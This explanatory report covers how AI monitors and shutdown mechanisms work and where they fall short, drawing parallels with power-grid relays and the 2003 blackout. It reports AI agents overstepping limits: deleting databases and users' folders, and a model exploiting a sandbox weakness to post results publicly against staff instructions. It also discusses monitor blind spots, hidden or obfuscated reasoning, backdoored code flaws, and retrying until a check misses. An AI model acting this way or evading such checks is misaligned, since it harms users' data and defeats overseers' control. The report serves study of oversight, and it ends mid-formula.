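# How far AI monitoring and shutdown mechanisms reach, and how their limits are set

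## What monitors and shutdown mechanisms are made of

An AI monitor is a person or program that observes an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can raise an alarm. A shutdown mechanism halts or limits the system, whether by refusing one request or by cutting power to a data centre. Both matter more now that AI systems do more than return text to a reader. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that AI agents can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services on a user's behalf. The article reports on an agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds in April 2026.

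Companies have built a collection of small monitoring and shutdown mechanisms, each of which watches something and can halt something. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that the red button people commonly imagine doesn't exist, because the most capable systems run across many computers and there is "no single plug to pull".

### Sensor, trigger and stop action

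Refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms have long used automatic shutdown. Under the process-industry standard IEC 61511, as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a safety system consists of "sensor(s), logic solver(s), and final element(s)". Lundteigen (2026), in a set of Norwegian university lecture notes also titled *Safety Instrumented Systems*, gives the example of a pressurised tank. A transmitter measures the pressure, and a controller signals a valve to close when the reading passes a fixed limit. The tank also has a lower limit, which only triggers an alarm.

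AI systems have the same parts. The sensor supplies the observation, such as the text of a command. The trigger is the condition that causes an alarm or a stop. The stop action halts or limits the system.

Monitors and shutdown mechanisms can attach to an AI system at several points. The model weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, stored in a file that does nothing until a company loads it onto specialised chips in cloud servers that it owns or rents. Each loaded instance is a running copy, and one file can supply thousands of copies at once. The harness is the ordinary software around each copy that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and holds its credentials. Tools are the programs that the harness can operate for the model, such as a command line or a web browser. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that authorise those operations on other systems,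 and user accounts link the activity to a customer. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI agents, Perez (2026) also counts the human users as a part of the system and warns that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

### Why ordinary software can halt a model's actions

As *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it, a harness determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call and when execution may stop. The model produces text and, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "never runs anything on its own".

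OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the exchange for developers in five steps. An application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details. The application runs the tool's code, then sends the result back to the model. The model then produces either a final answer or another tool call, which continues the loop.

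When a tool call arrives, the deletion or payment it requests exists only as text, and the harness can decline to execute it without the model's cooperation. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists several safeguards that developers can apply at this point, including permission checks, policy rules, checks on the details of the request and a pause for human approval. None of these depends on understanding why the model produced the request. For example, if a file-deletion tool accepts one path, a few lines of conventional code can refuse any path outside the permitted folder, whether the request came from a misunderstanding, a hostile instruction or a goal of the model's own.

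This power belongs to whoever runs the harness. Anthropic executes some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and a customer's application usually receives notice of those calls only after they have finished. The customer can switch such a tool off in advance but normally cannot refuse a particular call. A badly configured harness also wastes this power. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a model may perform well on a benchmark while the deployed harness gives it overly broad credentials, a weakness that tests of the model alone can miss.

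### One deletion, from command to closed session

Suppose a developer assigns a coding agent one folder and asks it to clear out old build files. The model returns a command-line tool call that would delete a folder and everything inside it, but the path points one level too high, at a folder that also holds the developer's other projects.

Coding agents have deleted users' files by mistake. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files in Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Sottiaux, the model tried to set a temporary home folder by changing the variable that holds the folder's location, then deleted the real one. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access with neither a sandbox (an isolated environment) nor automatic review. In *Critical incident*,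 a post on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user describes an agent that left its assigned repository and deleted the Documents folder. The user did not publish the full logs, so the account is unverified.

With a protective mechanism in place, the harness passes the text of the command to a monitor before running it. The command matches a rule that forbids deletion outside the assigned folder, so the harness refuses to run it and closes the session, leaving the other projects intact. *AgentWall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for agents on a user's own computer, has a similar scenario in which the software blocks an over-broad deletion or shows it to the user for approval.

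Each part of that mechanism can fall short on its own. The sensor supplies the text of the command, which may not be enough to determine which folder the command will reach. A path can contain a variable or pass through a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another location. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) therefore works out where each path leads and rejects any that leads outside the project folder. The text can also be incomplete. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested commercial classifiers that compare an agent's proposed actions with written rules. Ten models detected every hazard in 20 very long actions, but each detected only 65.2% when he cut the actions down to their opening portion. Switching between those models would not have helped, because the missing text caused the drop.

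A trigger based on a folder rule does not catch damage inside the permitted folder. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that policies controlling which files an agent may create, change or delete cannot prevent all unintended edits within a file the agent may change. A rule can also block harmless actions. In the project that *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes, the rules act on a whole command line, so when an agent joined a forbidden deletion to harmless configuration and compilation steps, the harness blocked all of them.

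A stop action that closes a session does not necessarily end a program the session has started. The CyberSec Guru, a security website and a weak source, describes a deletion script that ran in the background for four minutes, long enough for the drive to erase the underlying data. Recovery software could then list the file names but not restore the contents.

Timing matters just as much. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI revised its response procedure. Axios reports that an automated monitor now alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That may be quick enough for an intrusion that unfolds over days, but a nine-second deletion would finish before anyone opened the alert, so stopping it requires a check before execution.

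### Missed trips and false trips

Engineers say that a protective device "trips" when it acts. In a missed trip, the device fails to act when it should, and in a false trip, it acts when it should not. Perez shows that even an escalator's stop button can fail in both ways. At a station in Massachusetts in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button without cause can injure the people riding.

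A late trip can be as bad as a missed one. The North American power industry counts both as "misoperations", as Teafatiller explains in *ReliabilityFirst 2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*.

Lowering one kind of error usually raises the other, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a monitor gives every action a danger score $s$, and that the harness blocks the action when $s$ reaches a threshold $t$. Then

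- missed-trip rate $= P(s < t \mid \text{harmful})$
- false-trip rate $= P(s \geq t \mid \text{harmless})$

If the operator lowers the threshold $t$, the harness blocks additional actions as well as those it already blocked. Each additional block means one fewer missed trip if the action is harmful, or one more false trip if it is harmless. As long as the scores of harmful and harmless actions overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

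Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks on the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a fast filter examines riskier actions before they run, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check reduced false blocks to 0.4% but increased misses to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real dangerous actions, so by the usual statistical formula the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

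Even a low false-trip rate produces many false trips when danger is rare. If one action in a thousand is harmful, then out of 10,000 actions the full check would block about eight of the ten harmful ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. A similar effect may occur in power grids, where Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of reported misoperations.

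How much false trips matter depends on the disruption or danger they cause. Anthropic limits the disruption by refusing only the single action and letting the model look for a safer route. The software stops the model and turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process. Plant designers often accept false trips for the sake of safety. Lundteigen describes shutdown valves with a spring that closes them whenever the power fails, which protects the plant in an emergency but interrupts production if the power fails on an ordinary day. Accepting false trips would be wrong for an airbag, because one that inflates without a crash can make the driver lose control.

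The trade-off between missed detections and false alarms holds for a given sensor and rule, but a better rule can reduce both. Beno kept the threshold fixed and added written examples of what did and did not fall under each rule. One model's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. He works for a company that builds this kind of check, and language models wrote and labelled the test cases, so results on real traffic may be weaker. Still, detection improved on all 23 models in the comparison.

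A mechanism that asks a person about everything can still miss a lot. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their routine approval requests. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. Still, the decline over a session suggests that needless interruptions can cause people to miss real dangers.

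### When there are several mechanisms

How far a single mechanism reaches depends on what it monitors, what triggers a stop, and what the stop applies to. Power-grid engineers settle much of this in advance by giving each device a bounded zone to protect. In an AI system, the stop may apply to anything from one credential to the chips the system runs on.

When a system has several mechanisms, the order in which they act also matters. In Lundteigen's plant, that order is part of the design. The process shutdown system closes valves around the affected equipment when the pressure passes its limit. If that fails or takes too long, operators can activate the emergency shutdown system, which acts across the whole facility and can cut the main power.

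The order in which checks run can also defeat a protection. Claude Code applies a user's standing permissions before its classifier checks a command, and Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of active command-line users had written such a permission for shell commands. Many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode has to suspend the broad ones, because otherwise dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. In the coding-agent example, a path check, a classifier, an approval request and the provider's security staff might all respond to the same deletion. The system's builder has to decide which of them acts first and what the others should do if it fails.

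## How power grids bound what each protective device covers

Power-grid engineers have long had to decide which protective device acts first. A short circuit on a power line, called a fault, draws a very large current from the power stations and can wreck equipment within seconds. A protective relay measures the current, and often the voltage, at one point on the line and compares them with its settings. If the measurements match a fault, the relay triggers a circuit breaker, a switch strong enough to interrupt the current.

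A fault on one line also disturbs the current and voltage far from that line. If every relay that measured the disturbance tripped its breaker, one fallen branch could black out a region. Engineers therefore decide in advance which relay should act on a fault at each location, how long the others should wait, and the distance beyond which a relay should not respond at all.

### Zones that overlap at the breakers

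Engineers divide a grid into zones of protection and assign each one to a relay or group of relays. A zone usually contains a single piece of equipment, such as a generator, a transformer, a line or a busbar (the conductor in a substation where several lines meet), and has circuit breakers at its edges. When a fault occurs inside the zone, the relays open those breakers to disconnect the faulty part while keeping as much of the rest of the grid as possible in service, which engineers call selectivity.

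Engineers overlap neighbouring zones so that there is no gap between them. If the sensors for a line sat on the line's side of a breaker, and the sensors for the neighbouring busbar sat on the busbar's side, neither zone's relay would cover a fault inside the breaker. Engineers therefore place the line's sensors on the busbar's side and the busbar's sensors on the line's side, so that the breaker lies in both zones. A fault in the overlap disconnects both the line and the busbar, which is more than necessary, so designers keep the overlap as small as they can.

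Differential relays have the most exact boundaries. A differential relay compares the current entering a zone with the current leaving it. The two match in normal operation and during a fault elsewhere, because current that flows in also flows out. A difference means that current is escaping inside the zone. The zone ends where the sensors are, and the relay needs no delay. But because the relay doesn't respond to faults outside its zone, it can't back up a neighbouring relay that fails, and on a long line it needs a communication link between the two ends. Many relays therefore measure at only one point, and engineers set their boundaries using delays and estimated distances.

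### Putting the trips in order

In the simplest case, a chain of lines carries power one way, from a source to customers. Suppose the chain has three relays, each with a breaker at the start of its section. Relay C, next to the source, trips after 0.7 seconds of fault current. Relay B, in the middle, trips after 0.4 seconds, and relay A, nearest the far end, after 0.1 seconds.

| Where the fault is | Relays that the fault current passes | First trip | Who loses power |
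|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond A | C, B and A | A, after 0.1 s | Customers beyond A |
| Between B and A | C and B | B, after 0.4 s | Everyone beyond B |
| Between C and B | C only | C, after 0.7 s | Everyone beyond C |

When the fault lies beyond A, its current flows through all three relays and starts all three timers. Relay A trips at 0.1 seconds. If its breaker needs another 0.1 seconds to interrupt the current, the fault is over at 0.2 seconds, and relays B and C reset without tripping. If A's breaker sticks, the current keeps flowing and relay B trips at 0.4 seconds. This is backup protection, in which a second device acts only if the one nearest the fault has failed. Relay B doesn't need a message from relay A, because the continuing current shows that A has failed. When B trips, customers between B and A lose power even though their own section has no fault.

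The 0.3-second gap between neighbouring relays must allow for several small delays and errors. Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults*, a chapter of an engineers' handbook, lists the breaker's operating time, relay timing errors, errors in the current sensors, a safety margin, and overshoot, which is the short time a relay may continue to operate after the current has stopped. The handbook gives a typical gap of 0.4 seconds for old electromechanical relays and 0.3 seconds for digital ones. If the gap is too short, several relays trip for the same fault. More customers then lose power than necessary, and the repair crew can't easily tell where the fault is.

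This arrangement has an awkward cost. Faults nearest the source take the longest to clear, and they are also the most violent, because there is little cable in between to limit the current. In one of Schneider Electric's example networks, the largest fault current is 13,000 amperes at the relay next to the source, 2,300 at the next relay and 1,100 at the last. The heat that a current releases in a conductor grows with the square of the current and with time. With delays of 0.7 and 0.1 seconds, the ratio between the two ends of the chain is

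$$\frac{13{,}000^2 \times 0.7}{1{,}100^2 \times 0.1} \approx 980,$$

so a fault at the source would release almost a thousand times as much heat into each ohm of conductor before its relay tripped.

The delays also add up. With 0.3 seconds between neighbours, the tenth relay in a chain would wait 2.8 seconds. Equipment can withstand fault current only for so long, which limits how many layers of backup engineers can stack. According to a policy of NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, some of its 132-kilovolt equipment can carry fault current for three seconds. In the policy's worst case, one relay stage waits 2.4 seconds, a second adds 0.3, and the response to a failed breaker adds another 0.3, for a total of exactly three seconds.

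Engineers can also separate relays by the size of the current, since a fault further away usually draws less. In an example from Schneider Electric, a fault at the far end of a 200-metre cable draws 8,800 amperes, so a relay would have to trip at that value to cover the whole cable and nothing more. But moving the fault a few metres, past the next breaker, changes the current by only about 0.1%, which is too little for the relay to distinguish. When the supply is weak, the same fault draws at most 6,800 amperes, and the relay would not protect any part of the cable. The method works much better across a transformer, which limits current strongly. In the same network, a fault beyond the transformer draws about 2,200 amperes and a fault before it at least 5,250, so a setting of 2,860 separates them with a margin on both sides.

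Many relays combine time and current, and trip faster when the current is larger. For the most common curve, the trip time is

$$t = T \times \frac{0.14}{I_r^{0.02} - 1},$$

where $I_r$ is the measured current divided by the relay's current setting and $T$ is a multiplier that the engineer chooses. With $T = 0.1$, the relay trips after about one second at twice its setting and after 0.3 seconds at ten times its setting. Relays near the source can then clear the heaviest faults quickly and still wait for their neighbours on lighter ones.

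### Measuring distance with voltage and current

A high-voltage grid is a mesh, so current can reach a fault from both ends of a line. The size of that current depends on which power stations are running. GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Distance Relays* advises engineers to consider a distance relay where relays that measure only current are too slow or not selective enough. A distance relay divides the voltage $V$ by the current $I$ to get the impedance, $Z = V/I$, which is the circuit's opposition to alternating current, measured in ohms.

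A relay can use impedance to estimate the distance to a fault because every kilometre of a line adds roughly the same amount. On a line with an impedance of 0.3 ohms per kilometre, a short circuit 40 kilometres from the relay might draw 5,000 amperes and leave 60,000 volts at the relay. Dividing the voltage by the current gives 12 ohms, which corresponds to 40 kilometres. If fewer power stations are running and the fault draws only 2,500 amperes, the voltage at the relay falls to 30,000 volts and the result is still 12 ohms. The relay's boundary therefore stays in nearly the same place when the supply changes, which would not be true if the relay tripped at a fixed current.

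A relay's reach is the part of the system it protects, and a relay overreaches when it operates for a fault beyond its intended zone. A distance relay normally has several reaches, each with its own delay. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the final report on a blackout in 2003, describes the standard arrangement. Zone 1 covers about 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little more, and trips after a short delay. Ideology's *Distance Protection*, a technical help page, gives a typical zone 2 setting of about 120% of the line's impedance. Zone 3 extends well beyond the line and trips after one to two seconds, so that it can act if the relay or breaker on a more distant line fails. On the 30-ohm line, zone 1 would end at 24 ohms and zone 2 at 36.

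Zone 1 stops short of the end of the line because the relay can't measure distance exactly. If the zone extended the full 30 ohms, a measurement error of a few percent could make a fault just past the far end, on the next line, appear to be inside it. The relay would then immediately disconnect a healthy line. With the limit at 24 ohms, the relay would have to underestimate the impedance by about 20% to make the same mistake. *Security criterion for distance zone 1 applications in high SIR systems* examines the sources of such errors, including inaccurate sensors, wrong figures for the line's impedance, and mutual coupling, in which the current in one line induces a voltage in a line beside it. Engineers generally knew about these factors, but according to the paper they had no practical way to check a zone 1 setting against them with simple calculations. The paper proposes a method for doing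 so and recommends a shorter reach or a delay when a setting fails the check.

A second relay at the other end of the line trips instantly for faults in the last fifth, which is the part nearest to it. The first relay can't distinguish a fault just inside the line from one just beyond it, so it waits for the short zone 2 delay before opening its own end. Both relays trip instantly for faults in the middle 60% of the line.

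Engineers have names for the two qualities that these settings balance. Dependability means few missed trips, and security means few false trips. Kasztenny (2021), in *Settings Considerations for Distance Elements in Line Protection Applications*, describes the distance settings in these terms. The gap between the end of zone 1 and the end of the line is a security margin, and the stretch by which the longer zones go past the line is a dependability margin. Because the relay has both kinds of zone, the engineer doesn't have to choose a single compromise. The relay acts at once where the reading leaves little doubt, and waits where it is ambiguous. (Making several relays vote on a trip is another way to shift the balance.)

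A heavy enough load can fall inside zone 3, the longest zone, even when there is no fault. The ratio of voltage to current is normally much higher under ordinary customer demand than during a fault, but it falls when rising demand increases the current or when strain on the grid lowers the voltage. Load will hardly ever bring the ratio close to the low limit of a short-reach relay, but it can bring the ratio below zone 3's higher limit.

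### The blackout of 14 August 2003

This happened on the Sammis-Star line in Ohio and began the rapid part of the largest failure on record here. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

The trouble started with real faults in the hour after 15:05, when three 345-kilovolt lines in northern Ohio touched overgrown trees and their relays disconnected them. The Task Force found that these lines were carrying less than their rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and at 15:39 the smaller 138-kilovolt lines began to trip too. Meanwhile, FirstEnergy, the utility that ran this part of the grid, had lost its control-room alarms. According to the operators' logs, one operator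 knew of the failure at 14:14 and another only at 15:45, though staff may have written these entries later.

By the time Sammis-Star tripped, at 16:05:57, the voltage had fallen to 90.8% of normal and the current had reached 120% of the line's rating, on the investigators' model. There was no short circuit on the line or near it. But the ratio of voltage to current had dropped to

$$\frac{0.908}{1.20} \approx 0.76$$

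of its value at normal voltage and rated current. That brought it within the reach of the line's zone 3 relay, which tripped as it would have for a distant fault. The Task Force concluded that the relay "operated as it was designed to do". In the terms of the previous section it was still a false trip, because zone 3 is there to back up other relays and should not disconnect a line for load in an ordinary emergency.

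A delay of one or two seconds prevents a false trip when another relay is about to clear a distant fault, because the disturbance ends before the delay does. The relay's delay did not help that afternoon because there was no fault to clear and the overload lasted longer than the delay.

Losing Sammis-Star cut the 345-kilovolt path from southeastern into northern Ohio, and the power moved to other lines that were already heavily loaded. Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays or on relays that worked like them. Several zone 2 relays in Michigan reached past their own lines by more than 200% and had no deliberate delay for that extra reach. By 16:13, the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants.

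The Task Force found that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have prevented the blackout, but FirstEnergy had no automatic system for doing so and did not attempt it by hand. The Task Force did not hold the relays responsible for the blackout itself, but their trips removed the time in which anyone could have reacted. Without these trips, the report estimates, each line might have carried its overload for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before it got hot enough to sag into something and cause a real fault. One 138-kilovolt line did last 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rated load. The estimate is uncertain, since wind and the clearance under each span affect how long a line lasts, and nobody can know whether operators who had let the previous hour pass would have used the extra time well. Still, even 15 minutes would have been long compared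 with the seven minutes it took the blackout to spread from Ohio to much of the northeast.

Protective devices also helped to stop the blackout from spreading. Some line trips separated healthy areas from the unstable part of the grid, and those with enough generation to meet their own demand survived, as most of New England did. Swings in voltage and current weaken as they travel, and eventually they became too small to trip the next relay. The densely connected high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed much of the disturbance, so the blackout ended partly at boundaries that nobody had designed to contain it.

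### How much load a relay must tolerate

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes technical standards for the continent's grids. In February 2008, its board approved *PRC-023-1*, a standard on relay loadability, meaning how heavily a line can run before its relays treat the load as a fault. The standard requires owners of transmission lines and generators, and companies that distribute power, to choose relay settings that do not limit how much a line can carry but still protect the grid against all faults.

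The owner can choose among thirteen criteria for each end of a circuit. Under the first, a line relay must not operate at or below 150% of the circuit's highest seasonal rating, using the rating whose duration is closest to four hours. The owner has to check this under difficult conditions, with the voltage at 85% of normal and the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees.

At that test point, the ratio of voltage to current is $0.85/1.5 \approx 0.57$ of its value at normal voltage and rated current. For Sammis-Star it was about 0.76, so judging by the size of the ratio alone, a relay that passed the test would not have tripped there. But the angle between voltage and current also matters. Current lags voltage much further in a fault than under normal load, and a distance relay typically reaches furthest at the angles that faults produce. The overload on Sammis-Star had increased the line's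 reactive flow, the part of the flow associated with this lag, almost tenfold during the day. A relay that did not trip at 30 degrees would have had less margin at a larger angle.

The rule also reduces dependability. If an engineer shortens zone 3 so that it tolerates more load, the relay may no longer cover some of the distant faults for which it was the backup, so another device has to cover them. Many regions had already accepted this loss of coverage before the blackout and had removed zone 3 relays from lines of 230 kilovolts and above. A relay with a shorter zone 3 can still mistake load for a fault, but only at a higher load.

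### What the boundaries depend on

All of these settings depend on an accurate map of the network. Before engineers set any relays, Schneider Electric's handbook calls for a diagram of the system with the type and rating of every protective device, the impedance of every transformer, machine and feeder, and the largest and smallest fault currents that each device could carry. Engineers calculate these currents because they can't normally short-circuit a working grid to measure them. When someone adds a feeder to a ring-shaped network, engineers have to work out again which relays need to sense the direction of the current.

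Even a well-documented grid can have errors in its records. FirstEnergy assumed that the Sammis-Star line could carry 1,310 megavolt-amperes in both normal and emergency operation. Its neighbour and the regional coordinators used 950 for normal operation and 1,076 for emergencies, and the investigators could not establish when or why the figures had diverged. If the 120% in the Task Force's model refers to FirstEnergy's rating, as seems likely, the same current was about 165% of the neighbours' normal rating. A 150% limit therefore corresponds to quite different currents depending on whose rating the engineer uses.

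The builder of an AI agent can draw up a similar map of its tools, credentials and permitted folders. But the agent can make that map outdated as it works. For example, the deletion script that ran in the background for four minutes was a new process that no earlier map would have shown.

Relays also depend on faults having a physical signature. Lightning, wind and a tree branch all produce high current and low voltage, so the relay can respond correctly without any information about the cause. This signature is weaker in some places. GE Vernova (2025) gives the example of a line whose supply has an impedance of 40 ohms, eight times the line's own. A short circuit at the far end then draws little current and leaves only about a ninth of the normal voltage at the relay. The relay takes longer to reach a secure decision and is poor at detecting faults near the end of its zone. For short lines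 where the supply's impedance is more than four times the line's, GE Vernova suggests other types of protection, particularly differential relays, with a distance relay as backup.

Sammis-Star shows the opposite problem, in which a condition that is not a fault has the same signature as one. On a grid, this is rare enough that engineers can identify the main cases, such as heavy load at low voltage, and write a rule for them. With AI agents, it may be common. A command that deletes a folder of old build files can have exactly the same form as one that deletes a folder the user needs. The difference is what the user wanted, which can't be determined from the command alone.

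Finally, a relay's settings do not affect where faults occur. A branch is no more likely to fall on the last fifth of a line because zone 1 leaves it out. If faults are spread evenly, about a fifth of them will wait for zone 2 at a given end, and engineers can judge whether the equipment will withstand the delay. NERC can also publish its test points because doing so does not change where trees fall or lightning strikes. (These settings are not a defence against sabotage.) By contrast, an AI agent can change its behaviour after a stop, and sometimes its developers intend it to. When Claude Code refuses a command, for example, the model looks for another way to do the task. This is usually harmless, but if the model keeps trying until something gets through, a check that misses a fifth of harmful commands at random may miss far more than a fifth of harmful tasks.

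## How much of an AI system's activity a monitor sees

An AI monitor often examines only a sample of a system's activity, unlike a relay on a power line, which measures current continuously. Some activity leaves no record to sample, and the monitor may fail to recognise harm in what it does examine. To judge how much protection the monitor gives, an operator has to consider the combined effect of all three limits.

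### Effective coverage

Coverage is the share of a system's activity that a monitor can observe and actually examines. Effective coverage also takes into account how often the monitor recognises harm. To calculate it, the operator divides the activity into kinds, such as chats and coding sessions, multiplies three numbers for each kind $i$, and adds up the results:

$$C = \sum_i w_i \, e_i \, d_i$$

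Here $w_i$ is the weight of that kind of activity (the weights add up to 1), $e_i$ is the share of it that the monitor examines, and $d_i$ is the detection rate, the share of examined harmful cases that the monitor flags.

Suppose an AI company runs a public chat service, uses agents for its own research and engineering, and also has some use that nobody logs. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

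| Kind of activity | Examined | Detected | Weight by volume | Result | Weight by risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Internal agents | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Unlogged use | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Effective coverage | | | | 0.66 | | 0.46 |

Both figures are for the same monitor. If the risk weights accurately reflect where harm will occur, 0.46 is the chance that the monitor flags the next harmful case, so its missed-trip rate is 54%. The 0.66 figure doesn't measure that chance, because its calculation gives a harmless chat about recipes the same weight as an agent's command on a research cluster.

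$C$ is a weighted average of 0.90 for chat, 0.40 for internal agents and 0 for unlogged use, so the weights matter more than the headline figure. A company could report anything from 0 to 0.90 by choosing the weights, without changing its monitor. The weights also determine which improvement looks best. Raising the detection rate for chat by 0.1 adds 0.06 to effective coverage when activity is weighted by volume, but only 0.02 when it is weighted by risk. The same increase for internal agents adds 0.024 by volume and 0.056 by risk. A company that weighted by message volume would therefore improve the chat monitor, although the agents carry most of the risk.

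Risk weights are harder to obtain than message counts, which a company can take from its logs. The company has to estimate where harm is likely, and it can't tell from its logs how much use goes unlogged. If unlogged use carried 0.3 of the risk instead of 0.1, and the other weights shrank in proportion, effective coverage would fall from 0.46 to about 0.36.

The formula also assumes that harmful cases are no more common in the unexamined part of each kind of activity than in the examined part. This is usually reasonable for accidents, but it would be wrong for a model that behaved worse where nobody was watching. Anthropic makes a similar assumption in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It treats the gaps in its monitoring as probably similar to a fixed reduction in the detection rate, because it considers the model unlikely to exploit them. Anthropic would have to make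 that judgement again for a more capable model.

### From single messages to many agents

What a monitor can detect depends on how much it examines at once. A classifier that checks one message at a time can be fast enough to block the message, and it works well when the danger is clear from the words alone, as in a plain request for help with a weapon. But it can't detect a purpose spread over many requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report of the same name, gives the example of an attacker who uses a stolen account or key against the customer who owns it. Anthropic reported that it had caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

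Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this text may find an intention that the action alone doesn't reveal. In the earlier example of the agent that deletes the wrong folder, the reasoning might show whether the model had confused two paths or knew that the folder held other projects.

It is less clear how much seeing the model's reasoning helps a monitor. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model attempts a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. Anthropic's newer monitor flagged 97% of the attempts in which the model had written extended reasoning and 94% of those in which it had not. An older version flagged 94% and 89%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the attempts with and without reasoning were different, but in this test the monitors caught most attempts from the actions alone.

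A model may also do some of its thinking without writing it down. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report, Anthropic measured this by having Claude Opus 4.6 answer mathematics problems with no written reasoning. The model solved half of the problems that take a person about 2.4 minutes, or about 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeated each problem five times. If other kinds of thinking are similar, a long plan would have to appear in the text, where a monitor could read it, but an action like a nine-second deletion doesn't need a long plan. Anthropic says its risk assessment would be in doubt if a model could do dramatically more of its reasoning outside readable text.

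A model's reasoning is also less useful to a monitor if it misrepresents what the model is doing. Anthropic aims not to supervise chains of thought during training. Penalising a model for what it writes there could teach it to leave out the incriminating parts while behaving as before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the evidence on Opus 4.6's ability to obfuscate its reasoning was limited, because Anthropic had not used strong methods such as fine-tuning to bring the ability out. METR recommended a deeper investigation.

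OpenAI nevertheless relies heavily on reasoning text. According to Axios, the monitor that alerts its staff reads the agents' chains of thought, and the company believes it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI made that estimate after the intrusion, when it already knew what the monitor should have been looking for.

A monitor can also examine a whole sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company began to do this. In one test of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the office messaging service. The benchmark's instructions said to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post them there. OpenAI paused access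 to the model and built a monitor that reviews the sequence as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions" than before, and the company judged all the missed ones low severity. OpenAI didn't publish a detection rate. The model also didn't always misbehave in the same way when replayed, so the replayed actions differ from the original ones. The severity of a miss can also depend on luck. One of these low-severity misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

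Because the situations came from known failures, the test is a good check on whether OpenAI had fixed those failures but a weak guide to new ones. A further limit of examining sequences is that some actions may be impossible to undo by the time the monitor has seen enough of them to recognise a pattern.

Even a complete record of one agent can't show what a group is doing. According to Perez, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages in the Hugging Face case, an average of about 58 per agent. A monitor can see the scale of that exchange only by combining the agents' records. But similar actions across the combined records aren't evidence that the agents are cooperating, because copies of one model share the same weights and so often behave alike.

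Anthropic argues that it would probably notice a dangerous plan spreading among its agents even without a monitor dedicated to groups of agents. If a large piece of unusual information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, an employee or a researcher would likely come across it. The company limits this argument to attacks that take days or whose damage people can repair. The argument also depends on the agents using channels that someone reads.

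Developers can also watch how their own staff use a model before release. The staff are doing real work, so there is no test for the model to recognise and behave well for. But employees give it a narrower range of tasks than the public will, with fewer hostile ones. In one Anthropic exercise, researchers trained a model to add flaws to code only after someone had used it across several sessions. The company's pre-release audit missed the problem, though its monitoring of everyday use detects the behaviour when it occurs. Anthropic noted that its staff's current use would not have triggered the behaviour, so monitoring that use would have shown nothing wrong until the staff's habits or tools changed.

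### How much Anthropic examines

In February 2026, a Claude model monitored how Anthropic's staff used Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, it checked at least 10% of code edits and commands. The others had opted out, for example because they worked with customer data that required more privacy than the monitor could yet provide.

Ten percent is less of a limit than it appears, because the supervisor reads all the earlier actions of a session along with the one it is checking. If the company samples actions independently at a rate $e$, the chance that at least one of $n$ actions gets a check is

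$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

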